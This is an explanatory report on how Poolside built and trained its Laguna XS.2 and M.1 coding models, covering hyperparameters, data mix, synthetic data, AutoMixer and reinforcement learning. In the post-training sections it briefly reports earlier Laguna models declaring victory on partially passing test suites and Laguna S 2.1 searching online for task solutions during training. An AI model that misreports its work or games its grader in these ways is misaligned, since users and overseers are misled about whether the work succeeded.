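where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the active parameters lowers the best rate by about 28%, and doubling the tokens lowers it by about 17%.

For XS.2, N is 3 × 10⁹ and D is 3 × 10¹³. In base-10 logarithms, the calculation is 4.488 − 4.396 − 3.586 = −3.494, which gives a learning rate of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. That rate is for batches of 8 million tokens, the size used in the small runs. XS.2 used batches three times as large, whose gradients are less noisy and allow larger changes. By a standard rule, the rate rises with the square root of the batch size, which gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ × √3, or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. Poolside rounded this down to 5 × 10⁻⁴ for safety.

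XS.2 has only slightly more active parameters than the largest test model, but it trained on more than 60 times as many tokens as the longest test run, which used 480 billion. Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the formula. If the exponent for D were off by 0.05, the predicted rate would be off by about a quarter.

Poolside also applied the formula to Kimi K2, which has 32.6 billion active parameters. The formula gives a learning rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, whereas Kimi's developers used 2 × 10⁻⁴. Poolside says only that the two are within an order of magnitude and calls the comparison suggestive. The evidence is weaker than that, because the predicted rate is 75% higher than Kimi's, Kimi's rate may not have been the best choice, and Kimi differs in its data, schedule and version of Muon. The smooth run of XS.2 is better evidence, since it shows that 5 × 10⁻⁴ was not dangerously high,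 though we don't know whether another rate would have produced a better model.

### Extending the context window

Poolside pre-trained XS.2 on texts of about 4,000 tokens, because global attention takes more compute on longer texts. A model trained this way tends to fail on much longer texts. In the rotary encoding, the slowest-rotating pairs of numbers complete only a small part of a turn over 4,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, they reach angles that never occurred in training.

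Poolside therefore continued training after the main run, with 100 billion tokens at a length of 32K and another 100 billion at 128K. It used YaRN, a published method that slows the rotation of the slower pairs, so that long distances produce angles closer to those the model was already trained on. Only the global layers needed this, because the windowed layers never compare tokens more than 512 positions apart. The learning rate started at 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, where the main run had ended, and fell to 5 × 10⁻⁶. Poolside had found that raising it first gave worse results. To smooth out random variation, Poolside averaged the last ten saved versions of the model, giving more weight to the later ones.

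The two stages together used less than 1% of the tokens in pre-training. At the efficiencies in the table, they would have taken less than a day, even with the extra compute needed for attention over long texts.

Poolside extended the context window to 256K tokens without further training by doubling the scaling factor in the global layers. A distance of 200,000 tokens then produces roughly the same angles that 100,000 tokens did before. The model can process the longer text, but it was not trained on text that long, and nearby tokens become slightly harder to tell apart by position. Poolside used the 256K window for the benchmark results in its technical report and scored higher on three of four tests than at launch. However, it had also changed the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, so the longer window may not be the only cause of the gains.

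### The Model Factory

Poolside attributes XS.2's fast development mainly to the Model Factory, its internal system for preparing data and for training and testing models. In a July 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, *Inside the Model Factory*, Kant described model building as "90% engineering". He said the company measures itself by how quickly a researcher's idea becomes a trustworthy result and then part of the next model.

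Every experiment is a configuration written in code and stored in one shared repository. In *Titan, the Model Factory's furnace*, Rowell and Kant give the example of a search for a good batch size, in which a researcher writes a short script that generates a configuration for each candidate, then starts all the runs with a few clicks. Researchers can launch hundreds of experiments on a Friday and look at the results on Monday. The same training code, Titan, handles small experiments and full runs, so adopting a successful idea can be as simple as changing a setting. Titan builds on TorchTitan, a public project, with more than 2,200 changes.

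The system also records what each run depended on. Poolside can trace a finished model back to its training run, data and code, and a single training token back through filtering and rewriting to the original document. If someone finds a fault in a dataset, the records show which models it affected.

Poolside streams data to the chips during training. A service called Blender mixes the sources in the required proportions during the run, so researchers can change the mix with a setting and start training before all the data is ready. Kant said that many companies instead assemble a complete dataset first and copy it to the training machines, and have to repeat much of this work after every correction.

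Thousands of jobs compete for the same chips, and a scheduler decides which ones run where. Poolside's first scheduler relied on public software that made room for an urgent job by clearing whole machines, including any unrelated jobs on them. Under heavy load, placing a job could take tens of minutes. The company wrote a replacement that removes only the jobs it has to, choosing them to minimize lost work, and now places jobs in less than a minute. Poolside's *The Model Factory*, a page about the system, claims that experiments that once took weeks to schedule now run in under an hour.

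Large runs often break down because they use thousands of chips, any of which can fail. Rowell and Kant recall that training the first model, Malibu v1, involved weeks of "near continuous babysitting and debugging". Now the software tests each machine before a run. If training stops for, say, ten minutes, the software replaces the faulty machine and restarts from the last saved version. Engineers get a quiet alert after about half an hour and an urgent one after an hour. Kant told Latent Space that he could not recall a serious call-out in 2026, which would include the XS.2 run. He said something usually breaks in the first six hours of a new run, often because of a wrong setting, while staff are still watching.

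AI agents work in the same system. According to the technical report, they design and run ablations, monitor training, track down faults and analyse results. Kant said in July that agents had taken over more work in data than in any other area, and that people still supplied the ideas and helped with debugging. He estimated 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month, some of them very small, for fewer than 70 researchers and about 35 engineers, though he had not checked the latest count. Poolside has not measured how much time the agents saved in getting XS.2 ready in five weeks.

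Brandizzi, in *Poolside's Model Factory*, praised the company for showing "the assembly line" along with the model. The description is unusually detailed, but it comes from Poolside itself. The company did not release Titan or the records of its runs with XS.2, so outsiders cannot check how much time each part of the system saves.

### What the five weeks include

Kant told Latent Space that the five weeks run from the start of training to the release. A lot of work on XS.2 had to be finished before training could begin.

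| Work | When Poolside did it |
|---|---|
| Main pre-training run of XS.2 | Within the five weeks |
| Context extension to 128K | Within the five weeks |
| Post-training of XS.2 | Within the five weeks |
| Attention design and learning-rate formula | Before the run, for XS.2 |
| Vocabulary, most training code and stability fixes | Carried over from M.1 |
| Most of the post-training recipe | Developed on M.1 first |

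Preparatory experiments on attention and learning rates took about a sixth as much computation as XS.2's main run. For the attention comparison, Poolside trained eleven models, counting repeat runs, which took about 5 × 10²² operations by the same rule of thumb. The largest models in the learning-rate study took up to 4 × 10²² more. These figures exclude the smaller models in that study and the many models that Poolside trained to choose its data mix.

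Besides reusing code from M.1, Poolside started XS.2 as a list of changes to M.1's configuration and tested each change on smaller models first. Poolside had also already tried out post-training on M.1, so it could reuse that recipe with small adjustments. A researcher from outside the core post-training team ran the first stages of it for XS.2. XS.2's smaller size also helped. At 20 to 40% of peak speed, M.1 would have needed two to four months of computing on the 2,048 chips that XS.2 used, so it could not have been ready in five weeks on that hardware, however well Poolside had prepared.

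Poolside therefore spent the five weeks turning an already prepared design into a small model, which was still fast by its earlier standards. The notes to the Latent Space interview mention previous cycles of six months, and M.1 reached the public about four months after its pre-training had ended. Poolside has since come close to that pace with a larger model. According to Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026), that model has 118 billion parameters (8 billion active), began pre-training on 4,096 H200 chips on 22 May 2026, and came out 60 days later. It also had a head start, because it used the same pre-training data as Laguna XS 2.1, the successor to XS.2.

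## What were the models trained on?

Poolside trained both Laguna models on web pages, code repositories, educational texts, academic papers and synthetic data (text generated by other language models). According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, this data contained about 27 trillion unique tokens, and each model trained on more than 30 trillion. Each token was therefore used about 1.1 times on average, but the training software samples some sources far more heavily than others. A model may train on a small set of textbooks many times and leave much of the web data unused.

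Poolside published XS.2's training mix, the share of tokens that comes from each kind of source. The last column converts those shares to token counts for a run of 30 trillion tokens.

| Data group | Share of the XS.2 mix | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 30.6% | 9.2 trillion |
| Synthetic and code-text | 25.4% | 7.6 trillion |
| Web | 25.2% | 7.6 trillion |
| Maths | 9.0% | 2.7 trillion |
| Knowledge | 6.6% | 2.0 trillion |
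| Instruction-like text | 1.4% | 0.4 trillion |
| Academic papers | 1.1% | 0.3 trillion |
| Books | 0.7% | 0.2 trillion |

Poolside gives no percentages for M.1. It says only that XS.2 got substantially more web pages, synthetic and code-related text, and maths.

### How M.1 ran short of good text

For M.1, Poolside filtered web pages strictly, keeping only those very likely to be good. This works well for short training runs, which need relatively little text. For example, if a strict filter leaves 100 billion tokens of excellent educational material and the developers want it to make up 5% of the mix, a run of 1 trillion tokens uses half of it. A run of 30 trillion tokens needs 1.5 trillion tokens of that material, so each document appears 15 times.

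Poolside has not published the number of repeats. In *The Messy Reality of Scale*, a conference talk about Poolside's training, Abdin and McHardy (2026) said that repeating the best data had "saturated the model a little too early". A model learns less from each further pass through the same text, and each pass takes computing time that could be used for new text.

M.1's second problem was its data mix, which Poolside had set by hand. The company later concluded from small experiments that it had given some sources the wrong share. For XS.2, it loosened its web filter, used language models to rewrite good documents in new forms, and used software to choose the mix.

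### Ranking web pages instead of filtering them

The web pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes regular snapshots of the web. Poolside extracts the text from each page, selects the English pages and removes near-duplicates within each snapshot. It keeps duplicates across snapshots because this gave better results on tests of knowledge. Pages that keep reappearing are more likely to contain relevant facts, so removing all but one copy removes a disproportionate amount of good text. Because Poolside keeps these duplicates, the 27 trillion "unique" tokens probably include near-copies of the same page from different snapshots.

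To define what counts as useful, Poolside annotated a set of pages on two scales from 0 to 5, one for noise and one for information. A forum thread about splitting a restaurant bill could score high on both if it were full of adverts but contained a correct answer. A third 0-to-5 scale rates how much a page would contribute to training. Its order is slightly odd, since 0 means useless text and 1 means harmful text, such as misinformation. The most important boundary is between 2 and 3, where a page's benefits begin to outweigh its weaknesses.

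Poolside found that a single quality score was too coarse to predict well, so it used Propella, an openly available model that rates documents on many properties, and combined several of the ratings into one score. The combined ratings cover content quality, educational value, information density, integrity, the proportion of real content on the page, and commercial bias.

Poolside uses the score to reject pages that it is confident are pure noise, which removes 25.8% of the web samples. It sorts the rest into buckets by score and draws most of its training text from the upper buckets, with progressively less from the lower ones. It set the boundaries using blind comparisons between pairs of documents from either side of a proposed boundary, so that neighbouring buckets would differ noticeably in quality.

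Poolside reports that the new score recovers roughly 34% of the high-quality documents that its older rules and word-based classifiers had excluded. Taken literally, this means that about two thirds of those documents are still excluded, which is surprising for a filter meant to remove only noise. Poolside may instead mean that the old rules had excluded 34% of all high-quality documents and that the new score recovers them. In either case, the 34% and the 25.8% are shares of different things, so the difference between them is meaningless.

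Another reason Poolside kept some weaker pages is that the top-scoring ones leaned heavily towards science and reasoning, so using only those would have made the training data less varied. Poolside says the looser filter yields about twice as many unique tokens as a strict one with no loss in performance, including in longer training runs. It has not published the scores behind that claim.

### From a seed document to synthetic text

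Rewriting a document lets a model learn from the same content again in different words. Most of Poolside's synthetic tokens come from pipelines that rewrite documents in this way. One of them turns raw code into code with explanatory text. It might work as follows with the bill-splitting file from the restaurant app as the seed.

1. The software selects the file and removes parts that are of no use, such as a long licence notice.
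2. It attaches metadata that describes the desired result, for example a tutorial for beginners with an explanation before each block of code.
3. A language model receives the file and the metadata and writes the tutorial. The function comes from the seed, while the model adds an explanation of how rounding can lose a cent.
4. A filter checks the quality of the result. It might reject a tutorial that breaks off halfway or leaves out part of the function.
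5. The software tidies the formatting of an accepted tutorial and adds it to the synthetic pool.

Poolside writes such a pipeline as a chain of functions, to be read from right to left:

P = post ∘ f ∘ G ∘ pre

Here *pre* prepares the seed, *G* is the generating model, *f* is the filter and *post* does the final clean-up. With different metadata, the same file could also become a dialogue or a list of questions and answers. Poolside's rewriting formula has a quality filter but no separate step for checking facts, so a fluent but wrong explanation could get through.

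More elaborate pipelines do include such checks. Some build a text in several stages and drop intermediate results that score below a threshold. Poolside used these to produce textbooks and questions based on a source document. Others convert maths problems into code or translate code from one programming language to another. In a fourth type, models take turns; for example, one revises a task and another judges it. Rewriting produced on the order of trillions of tokens, multi-stage pipelines hundreds of billions, and the other two types tens of billions each.

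The choice depends on cost and difficulty. A fairly small model can rewrite a document, because the document supplies most of the content. According to Abdin and McHardy, a model given too hard a task falls back on its biases, and its output becomes less correct and less varied. Poolside therefore splits difficult tasks into easier steps. Its internal system, Hive, runs these steps as a queue of agents, and other models choose which agent runs next and write its instructions.

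In the same talk, Abdin presented an experiment comparing a data mix that repeated seed documents with one that replaced some of the repeats with rewritten versions. The mix with rewrites generally did better across six benchmarks. She warned against reading much into the exact numbers, but the result supports using rewrites to reduce repetition. It doesn't show that synthetic text could replace natural text, and Poolside doesn't propose that.

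### Why are there two figures for synthetic data?

Poolside says that synthetic data made up about 13% of XS.2's training mix and came from a pool of about 4.4 trillion generated tokens. The figures are consistent, since 13% of the 30 trillion training tokens is 3.9 trillion, slightly less than the pool.

The 25.4% for "synthetic/code-text" in the published mix is harder to explain. It comes to 7.6 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as 13% would be, and the technical report does not reconcile the two figures. Post-training data cannot explain the gap, because Abdin and McHardy say the 13% covers only pre-training.

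The most likely explanation is that the larger group also contains natural text about code, such as documentation. If the 13% figure is right, at least 12.4 of the group's 25.4 percentage points must be natural text. The natural part would be larger if Poolside counted rewritten web pages under "web" and converted maths problems under "maths". Either way, it would be wrong to describe a quarter of XS.2's training data as synthetic.

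The pool has kept growing and had reached 6 trillion tokens by the time of the talk. All of this text is available for later models, but XS.2 did not train on all of it.

### How AutoMixer chooses the proportions

Poolside sorted its data into more than 50 groups, far too many for people to find the best proportions by trial and error. It built AutoMixer to do this with small models, adapting earlier published methods such as RegMix. (Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixer*, had already used the name for a different method.)

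In a simplified example with two sources, code and web pages, the developers start with a mix they believe is good, half code and half web pages.

1. They train three small models on mixes with 30%, 50% and 70% code.
2. They test each model. In this example, the coding scores are 20, 26 and 32, and the common-sense scores are 55, 53 and 51.
3. They fit a formula to each set of scores. With c as the share of code, from 0 to 1, the coding score is 11 + 30c and the common-sense score is 58 − 10c.
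4. They look for the mix with the highest predicted total. The total is 69 + 20c, so the formula favours a mix of pure code.

No small model trained on anything close to pure code, so that prediction is unreliable. AutoMixer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting mix. The penalty is a fixed strength λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In the toy example it is

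penalty = λ × [c ln(c/0.5) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/0.5)]

which is zero at the starting mix. With λ set to 20, the results are:

| Share of code | Gain in predicted total | Penalty | Gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 73% | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 13.9 | −3.9 |

The best choice is now about 73% code. A larger λ would keep the mix closer to half and half. This example weights the coding and common sense scores equally, but a company that cared only about coding would end up with more code.

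For each real search, Poolside trained about 60 models of roughly 0.5 billion parameters, each on about 60 billion tokens. Each model's data mix was a random variation on a starting mix that people had designed. Poolside then fitted a separate formula for each of five areas (coding, mathematical reasoning, science and technology, common sense, and general knowledge), using curves rather than the straight lines of the toy example. Besides the penalty, AutoMixer has a hard limit on how far the final mix can move from the starting mix.

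By the usual rule of thumb, training 60 such models takes at most about 1.1 × 10²² operations, or 2% of the computation for XS.2's main run. A search therefore takes little enough computation to repeat when the data changes.

Sixty models are not many for estimating the effects of more than 50 sources. Even a straight-line formula has about one unknown per source, so there are barely more test results than unknowns, and chance can distort the estimated effect of any single source. Starting from a good mix and staying near it limits the harm from such errors. Some of the patterns Poolside reports are also plausible. Synthetic and curated code raised coding scores, general web text tended to lower them, and varied maths pages from the web helped most with maths. Poolside does not report how accurately the formulas predicted the scores of new mixes.

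Short runs can also hide the problem M.1 had with repeated data. If a source of 10 billion tokens makes up 1% of the mix, it supplies 600 million tokens to a small model without repeating any documents. In a run of 30 trillion tokens, the same share means 30 passes through the source. Poolside says it simulates the target repetition rate but doesn't explain how. One way would be to give the small model only 20 million tokens from that source and repeat them 30 times.

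### Did the new mix help?

Poolside compared the optimized mix with the hand-designed one on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | short programming tasks | +43% |
| MBPP+ | short programming tasks | +15% |
| GSM8K | school maths | +41% |
| MMLU | general knowledge | +5% |
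| LiveCodeBench (held out) | competition programming | +39% |
| APTBench (held out) | potential as an agent | +35% |
| BigCodeBench (held out) | programming with software libraries | +16% |
| ARC-C | school science questions | −6.8% |
| WinoGrande | common sense | −1.4% |
| HellaSwag | common sense | −1.3% |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. HumanEval+ has 164 tasks. If the model with the old mix solved 33 of them (20%), an increase of 43% would bring it to about 47 (29%). If it started at 10%, the same increase would add only about 4 points. The drop in ARC-C is also relative, so a model that started at 50% would end up at 46.6%. Poolside does not give the starting scores, so readers cannot tell how large any of these changes were in absolute terms.

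The gains in coding and maths are large and appear on many tests, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. The held-out results matter most because Poolside did not use those benchmarks to choose the mix. The improvement on them shows that AutoMixer did more than tune the data to particular questions. But LiveCodeBench tests much the same skill as HumanEval+, so the rise on APTBench is more informative for a coding agent. The drops of about 1% on common-sense tests could be noise, but the larger drop on ARC-C looks like a real effect of favouring code and maths.

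The trial used only 5% as many tokens as XS.2's main run, and Poolside reports no comparison of the two mixes at full scale. XS.2 also differs from M.1 in its architecture and training schedule, so comparing their final scores would not isolate the effect of the data.

Brandizzi points out that AutoMixer produces one fixed mix, although a model may need different data early and late in training, and suggests repeating the search during the run. XS.2's proportions may have changed during training, because Poolside refers to a "stage-1 mix" and calls the published percentages "aggregated". It has not published the proportions for each stage.

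### What remains undisclosed

Poolside describes its methods in detail but reveals little about the documents it trained on. It names Common Crawl as its web source but does not list the code repositories, their licences, the books or the academic collections. It also does not give the share of each programming language, how many times XS.2 was trained on each source, or which models generated the synthetic pre-training data. The identity of those models matters because Poolside says it trains its models from scratch, and a model trained on generated text can pick up another model's errors and habits.

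Poolside may train models on what users enter unless they opt out, and may obtain datasets through commercial agreements, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2026), dated the day before the release. The policy covers Poolside's services in general, so it is not evidence that Laguna was trained on either kind of data.

Brandizzi attributes Poolside's silence about its data sources to European copyright law, under which he says a company risks lawsuits by naming its sources. He contrasts Poolside with the publicly funded Swiss developers of Apertus, who released their model's training data. His explanation assumes that Poolside is a European company, though its headquarters are in San Francisco. Poolside has not given a reason.

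NVIDIA's page on XS.2's successor, *Laguna XS 2.1* (2026), lists the training datasets and their size as "Undisclosed", so Poolside has not become more open about data with the newer model.

In its description of its pre-training data, Poolside also doesn't mention removing benchmark questions and their solutions. Many are on public websites and in public repositories, and a rewritten copy would be harder to find than the original.

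## How were the models taught to work as coding agents?

Poolside post-trained both Laguna models in three stages. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, the first stage, mid-training, used about 60 billion tokens of mixed examples. The second, supervised fine-tuning, made up to three passes over 40 billion tokens, most of them from records of coding sessions. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the models learned from their own attempts. The first two stages together processed at most 180 billion tokens, about 0.6% of the pre-training total.

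### Mid-training on conversations

In the first two stages, the models still learn by predicting the next token, but from conversations that contain instructions, replies, tool calls and tool output. Poolside devoted about 40% of mid-training to logic and reasoning, 30% to coding and agent work, and 30% to general chat. The reasoning examples include text in which the model works through a problem before answering.

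Each training step used 128 sequences of up to 131,072 tokens, long enough for a whole coding session. At that batch size, 60 billion tokens took about 3,600 steps. The learning rate peaked at 0.00001, a fiftieth of the peak in XS.2's pre-training. A low rate makes the model less likely to lose what it learned earlier.

Conversations need special tokens to mark boundaries, such as where the model's turn begins and ends and where its reasoning stops. These markers were in the Laguna vocabulary from the start, but pre-training never used them, so their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them) were still random. XS.2 tolerated this, but in M.1 the random embeddings caused sudden jumps in the gradient and left some experts dead. Poolside fixed this by initializing each marker's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the ordinary tokens that spell its name. It then trained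 only the input embeddings and the output layer for 100 steps before training the rest of the model as well.

The mix of examples also caused early versions of the model to sometimes skip reasoning, or produce degenerate reasoning, when tested without tools. Poolside fixed this by balancing the examples so that tools, reasoning and long sessions appeared in suitable proportions across all subjects.

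### Fine-tuning on finished sessions

Supervised fine-tuning narrows the training to the work the models are meant to do. The model learns to reproduce complete trajectories. Poolside lists four parts of the dataset:

| Part | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Agentic coding without reasoning | about 30% |
| Agentic coding with reasoning | about 45% |
| Maths problems for agents | about 3% |
| Other tasks, to prevent forgetting | about 22% |

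Poolside also says that about 85% of the fine-tuning tokens are agentic trajectories, but the first three parts add up to only 78%. The higher figure may describe another version of the dataset.

The two coding parts contain the same number of examples, but the second is one and a half times as long because it includes reasoning. Training on examples with and without reasoning suits a model whose users can switch reasoning on or off. Poolside planned three passes through the data but allowed training to stop early based on test scores.

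### How a public commit becomes a task

Fine-tuning needs tasks for which someone can produce good trajectories, and reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can grade. Poolside made many tasks of both kinds from commits, the saved changes that make up a software project's history. A commit that fixes a bug often also adds a test for it.

If the developer of the restaurant app had published the fix for the lost cent and the new test in one commit, the pipeline would use that commit as follows.

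1. It takes the project as it was before the fix, with a problem statement drawn from the commit.
2. It separates the new test from the fix and hides both from the model.
3. It applies the real fix and runs the hidden test, which must pass. If it fails, the test or the environment is faulty.
4. It runs the hidden test again with an empty answer, meaning no fix at all. This time the test must fail.

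The last step removes commits whose tests don't check the change. If the developer had fixed the bug without adding a test, the pipeline would reject the commit, because the sums in the old suite all divide evenly and the suite would pass with or without the fix.

Poolside also filtered the tasks by repository popularity and code quality, and sometimes kept only one task per repository for variety. About 236,000 commits yielded 30,000 to 60,000 tasks, or 13 to 25%. A year earlier, the Chinese company MiniMax had used "several thousand" software engineering tasks to train the model it described in *MiniMax-M1* (2025).

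These checks require a working copy of the project. Chen, Chawa and colleagues (2026) say in *MindForge* that it is tedious to set up a working environment by hand for the project at the right point in its history, and to write a script that reports whether the bug is gone. They used AI agents to do both for about 3,900 proposed code changes. Poolside's platform for running code covers roughly a million repositories, and agents increasingly write the build instructions for projects that don't build as they are.

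The two test runs show that the hidden tests distinguish the real fix from no fix, but the tests may still reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. For example, if a hidden test requires the spare cent to go to the first diner, a solution that gives it to the last diner fails, even if the problem statement never mentioned the order. A function that works only for $10.00 and three people might pass. Poolside does not report how often either error occurs. Because the commits are public, their solutions are too, and the later Laguna S 2.1 often searched for them online during training, according to The Decoder's *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model*.

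### Instructions and other harnesses

Users often give a coding agent standing rules, such as which tools it may use or how it should format its answer. These go in the system message, which the harness sends before the task. Poolside found that models tended to stop following such rules during reinforcement learning unless earlier training had covered them. Without that training, more than half of the agentic tasks earned no reward, because the model broke a rule before any of its code was evaluated.

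To prevent this, Poolside had a language model write extra rules suited to each task and add them to the system message. Another model then produced a trajectory under those rules, so each example showed how to solve the task while following the rules. To measure progress, Poolside built a language-model judge that splits a system message into separate requirements and checks the trajectory against each one, and compared the judge's verdicts with human annotations. Poolside says the new examples improved both rule-following and the share of tasks solved on a modified version of the SWE-bench Verified test, but it gives no figures.

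Poolside also added 1.3 billion tokens of trajectories from other harnesses, including OpenHands, OpenCode and Mini-SWE-Agent. It kept their peculiarities, such as periodic reminders, helper agents and ways of shortening a long session. This variety improved results in Poolside's internal tests, although these trajectories made up only about 3% of one pass through the fine-tuning data.

### How reinforcement learning scores an attempt

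Fine-tuning can only teach a model to imitate existing sessions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the better ones. Each attempt starts in a fresh container, an isolated environment with the project and its tools. Several thousand containers exist at any moment, and the software deletes each one after scoring the result.

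A series of checks determines the reward, and the first one that an attempt fails settles it.

| Order | Check | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malformed tool call or message | −0.1 |
| 2 | Model stops before a minimum number of tool calls | −0.1 |
| 3 | Attempt reaches the time or step limit | 0 |
| 4 | Verifier | 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail |

The verifier is the project's own tests for tasks in a code repository, and a script that inspects the container's final state for terminal tasks. For maths problems, which the model has to solve by running code, the verifier checks that the answer exactly matches the correct number.

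The model receives a penalty of 0.1 for giving up at once but none for trying and failing, so it does better by continuing even when it expects to fail. However, the penalty no longer applies once the model has made a minimum number of calls, which Poolside has not published. Poolside later wrote in its announcement of Laguna S 2.1 that earlier Laguna models would "declare victory on a partially-passing test suite" or drop an approach shortly before it worked. It allowed S 2.1 longer attempts with more turns, and considers this a likely reason for that model's persistence.

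Another penalty, of 0.05, applies only to the tokens of a step whose tool call caused an error. All other penalties and rewards depend on how the attempt ended. Poolside does not say whether a failing test counts as a tool error. Counting it would be a poor choice, because writing a test that fails is a good way to reproduce a bug, as in the restaurant example.

The verifier's reward applies to every token the model produced in the attempt. A successful session of 200 steps may include 50 wasted ones, and training reinforces those too. The method works only on average, over many attempts: useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, so their probability rises more than that of wasted steps.

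### Comparing attempts at the same task

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since the task may have been easy. Poolside therefore has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt with the others. The score that results is called the advantage:

baseline = sum of (tokens × reward) over the other attempts ÷ total tokens in the other attempts

advantage = reward − baseline

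The token counts include only what the model wrote, not tool output. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. If the last three contain 90,000 tokens in total, 40,000 of them in the successful fourth attempt, the baseline for the first attempt is 40/90, or about 0.44.

| Attempt | Reward | Tokens | Baseline | Advantage | Advantage without length weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
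| 2 | 0 | 20,000 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 30,000 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 40,000 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each attempt's baseline excludes its own reward, which would otherwise raise the standard the attempt has to beat. *Back to Basics* (2024) had applied this leave-one-out method to language models, weighting every attempt equally. The method needs no second model to estimate how hard a task is, but generating several attempts per task takes time.

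Poolside added the weighting by length. It doesn't explain why, but the loss counts every token equally, so it makes sense to compare an attempt with the average token rather than the average attempt. The weighting makes long attempts count for more, whether they succeed or fail. In the example, the long success has four times as many tokens as the short one and a higher advantage, so its total weight is about six times as large.

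If all attempts at a task succeed, or all fail and earn a reward of 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Poolside therefore measured how often the model solved each task before reinforcement learning began, and dropped the tasks it always or never solved. It sampled the rest in proportion to their failure rate, so a task the model solved 20% of the time came up four times as often as one it solved 80%. The model may have become able to solve some of the tasks that were too hard at the start, but Poolside does not mention bringing them back.

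### Why training does not wait for the attempts

Attempts at real software tasks vary widely in length. If training waited for a whole batch to finish, most of the chips would sit idle while the longest attempts ran. Cutting those attempts off would leave the training data with too few of the long tasks the models are built for.

Poolside generated attempts and trained the model at the same time, on separate chips. One group of chips put scored attempts in a queue, and the other took them from the queue to update the model. Poolside used two to three times as many chips for generating attempts as for training. After every second update, the training chips sent the new parameters to the chips generating attempts, which took less than five seconds for M.1's 450 GB.

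The drawback is that attempts become stale, because the model has been updated by the time they reach the front of the queue. Poolside decided not to use attempts that were more than 10 updates old, but none in the final runs reached that limit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a limit of 8 worked best for a model with 8 billion parameters that was learning maths. In their tests, a similar continuous system reached about the same final score as a method that worked in batches, but with less computing. The limits of 8 and 10 are not strictly comparable, because an update can use more or less data.

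A long session can also span several versions of the model. Poolside ensures that each response comes from only one version, and it clears the KV cache after every update so that an older version's cache doesn't affect later responses. Khatri and colleagues let their model continue with the old cache, which avoids recalculating it. Poolside's launch post says that updates don't disrupt running requests, but the technical report says that they delay responses. Most likely, a session pauses briefly and then continues.

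Even with the same parameters, the two groups of chips can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, because they run different software and round numbers differently. MiniMax found that such differences kept its model from improving at all until the company calculated the output layer in 32 bits. Khatri and colleagues made the same change, and the pass rate their model was approaching rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

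To guard against such mismatches, Poolside passes the model's original tokens to the trainer instead of converting the text to tokens again, which might split a variable name differently. It also tested generating attempts with 8-bit parameters. This caused no visible instability, but it widened the mismatch between the two groups of chips, and Poolside couldn't predict how that would develop over many days. For the final runs it kept the parameters at 16 bits and stored only the KV cache in 8. The smaller cache roughly doubled the number of sessions that fit in memory.

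### Correcting for stale attempts

An old attempt reflects what an older version of the model tended to do. The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution by a ratio:

ratio = token's probability under the current model ÷ its probability when the model generated it

If the current model would choose a token half as often as the old version did, the token is twice as common in the old attempts as it should be, and weighting it by a ratio of 0.5 corrects for this. But the ratio can become very large for a token the old version rarely chose, and a few such tokens can then dominate an update.

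Poolside limits the ratio with a method called CISPO, short for clipped importance sampling policy optimization. For each token, the loss is

loss = −clip(ratio, 0, 5) × advantage × log(probability of the token)

where "clip" replaces any ratio above 5 with 5. The lower limit of 0 has no effect, since a ratio of probabilities is never negative. Take a token from the fourth attempt above, which had an advantage of 0.83. If its probability has risen from 2% to 6%, the ratio is 3 and the token gets a weight of 2.5. If it has risen from 1% to 8%, the ratio of 8 becomes 5, and the weight is 4.2 instead of 6.7.

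MiniMax developed CISPO to fix a problem with GRPO, a widely used earlier method. GRPO also limits the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, but a token from a successful attempt stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds the upper limit. MiniMax found that this removed rare words such as "However" and "Wait" from the updates, even though they often mark the point where a model reconsiders its approach. CISPO keeps these tokens in the update and caps their weight. The cap makes the correction slightly inaccurate but the updates steadier.

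Poolside's printed formula seems to omit a detail. MiniMax's version treats the clipped ratio as a constant when calculating the gradient. Otherwise, the gradient would also include changes in the ratio, which contains the token's probability p. The formula would then depend on p × log(p), which falls as p rises from 0 to about 0.37. After a success, training would therefore make any token with a probability below about 37% less likely, when it should make it more likely. Poolside's code almost certainly treats the ratio as a constant too, since the models could hardly have improved otherwise.

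Poolside chose CISPO after comparing it with GRPO and another method, GSPO, which uses one ratio for a whole attempt. Poolside reports that CISPO gave the best combination of quality and stability, but it did not publish the scores. Outside evidence, mostly from maths, supports the choice. In MiniMax's test, CISPO matched DAPO, a refined form of GRPO, in half as many steps. Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO and GSPO performed much better than DAPO, with CISPO slightly better than GSPO late in training. The best sign that CISPO suits agentic work is that MiniMax kept it for its later models, as it explains in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

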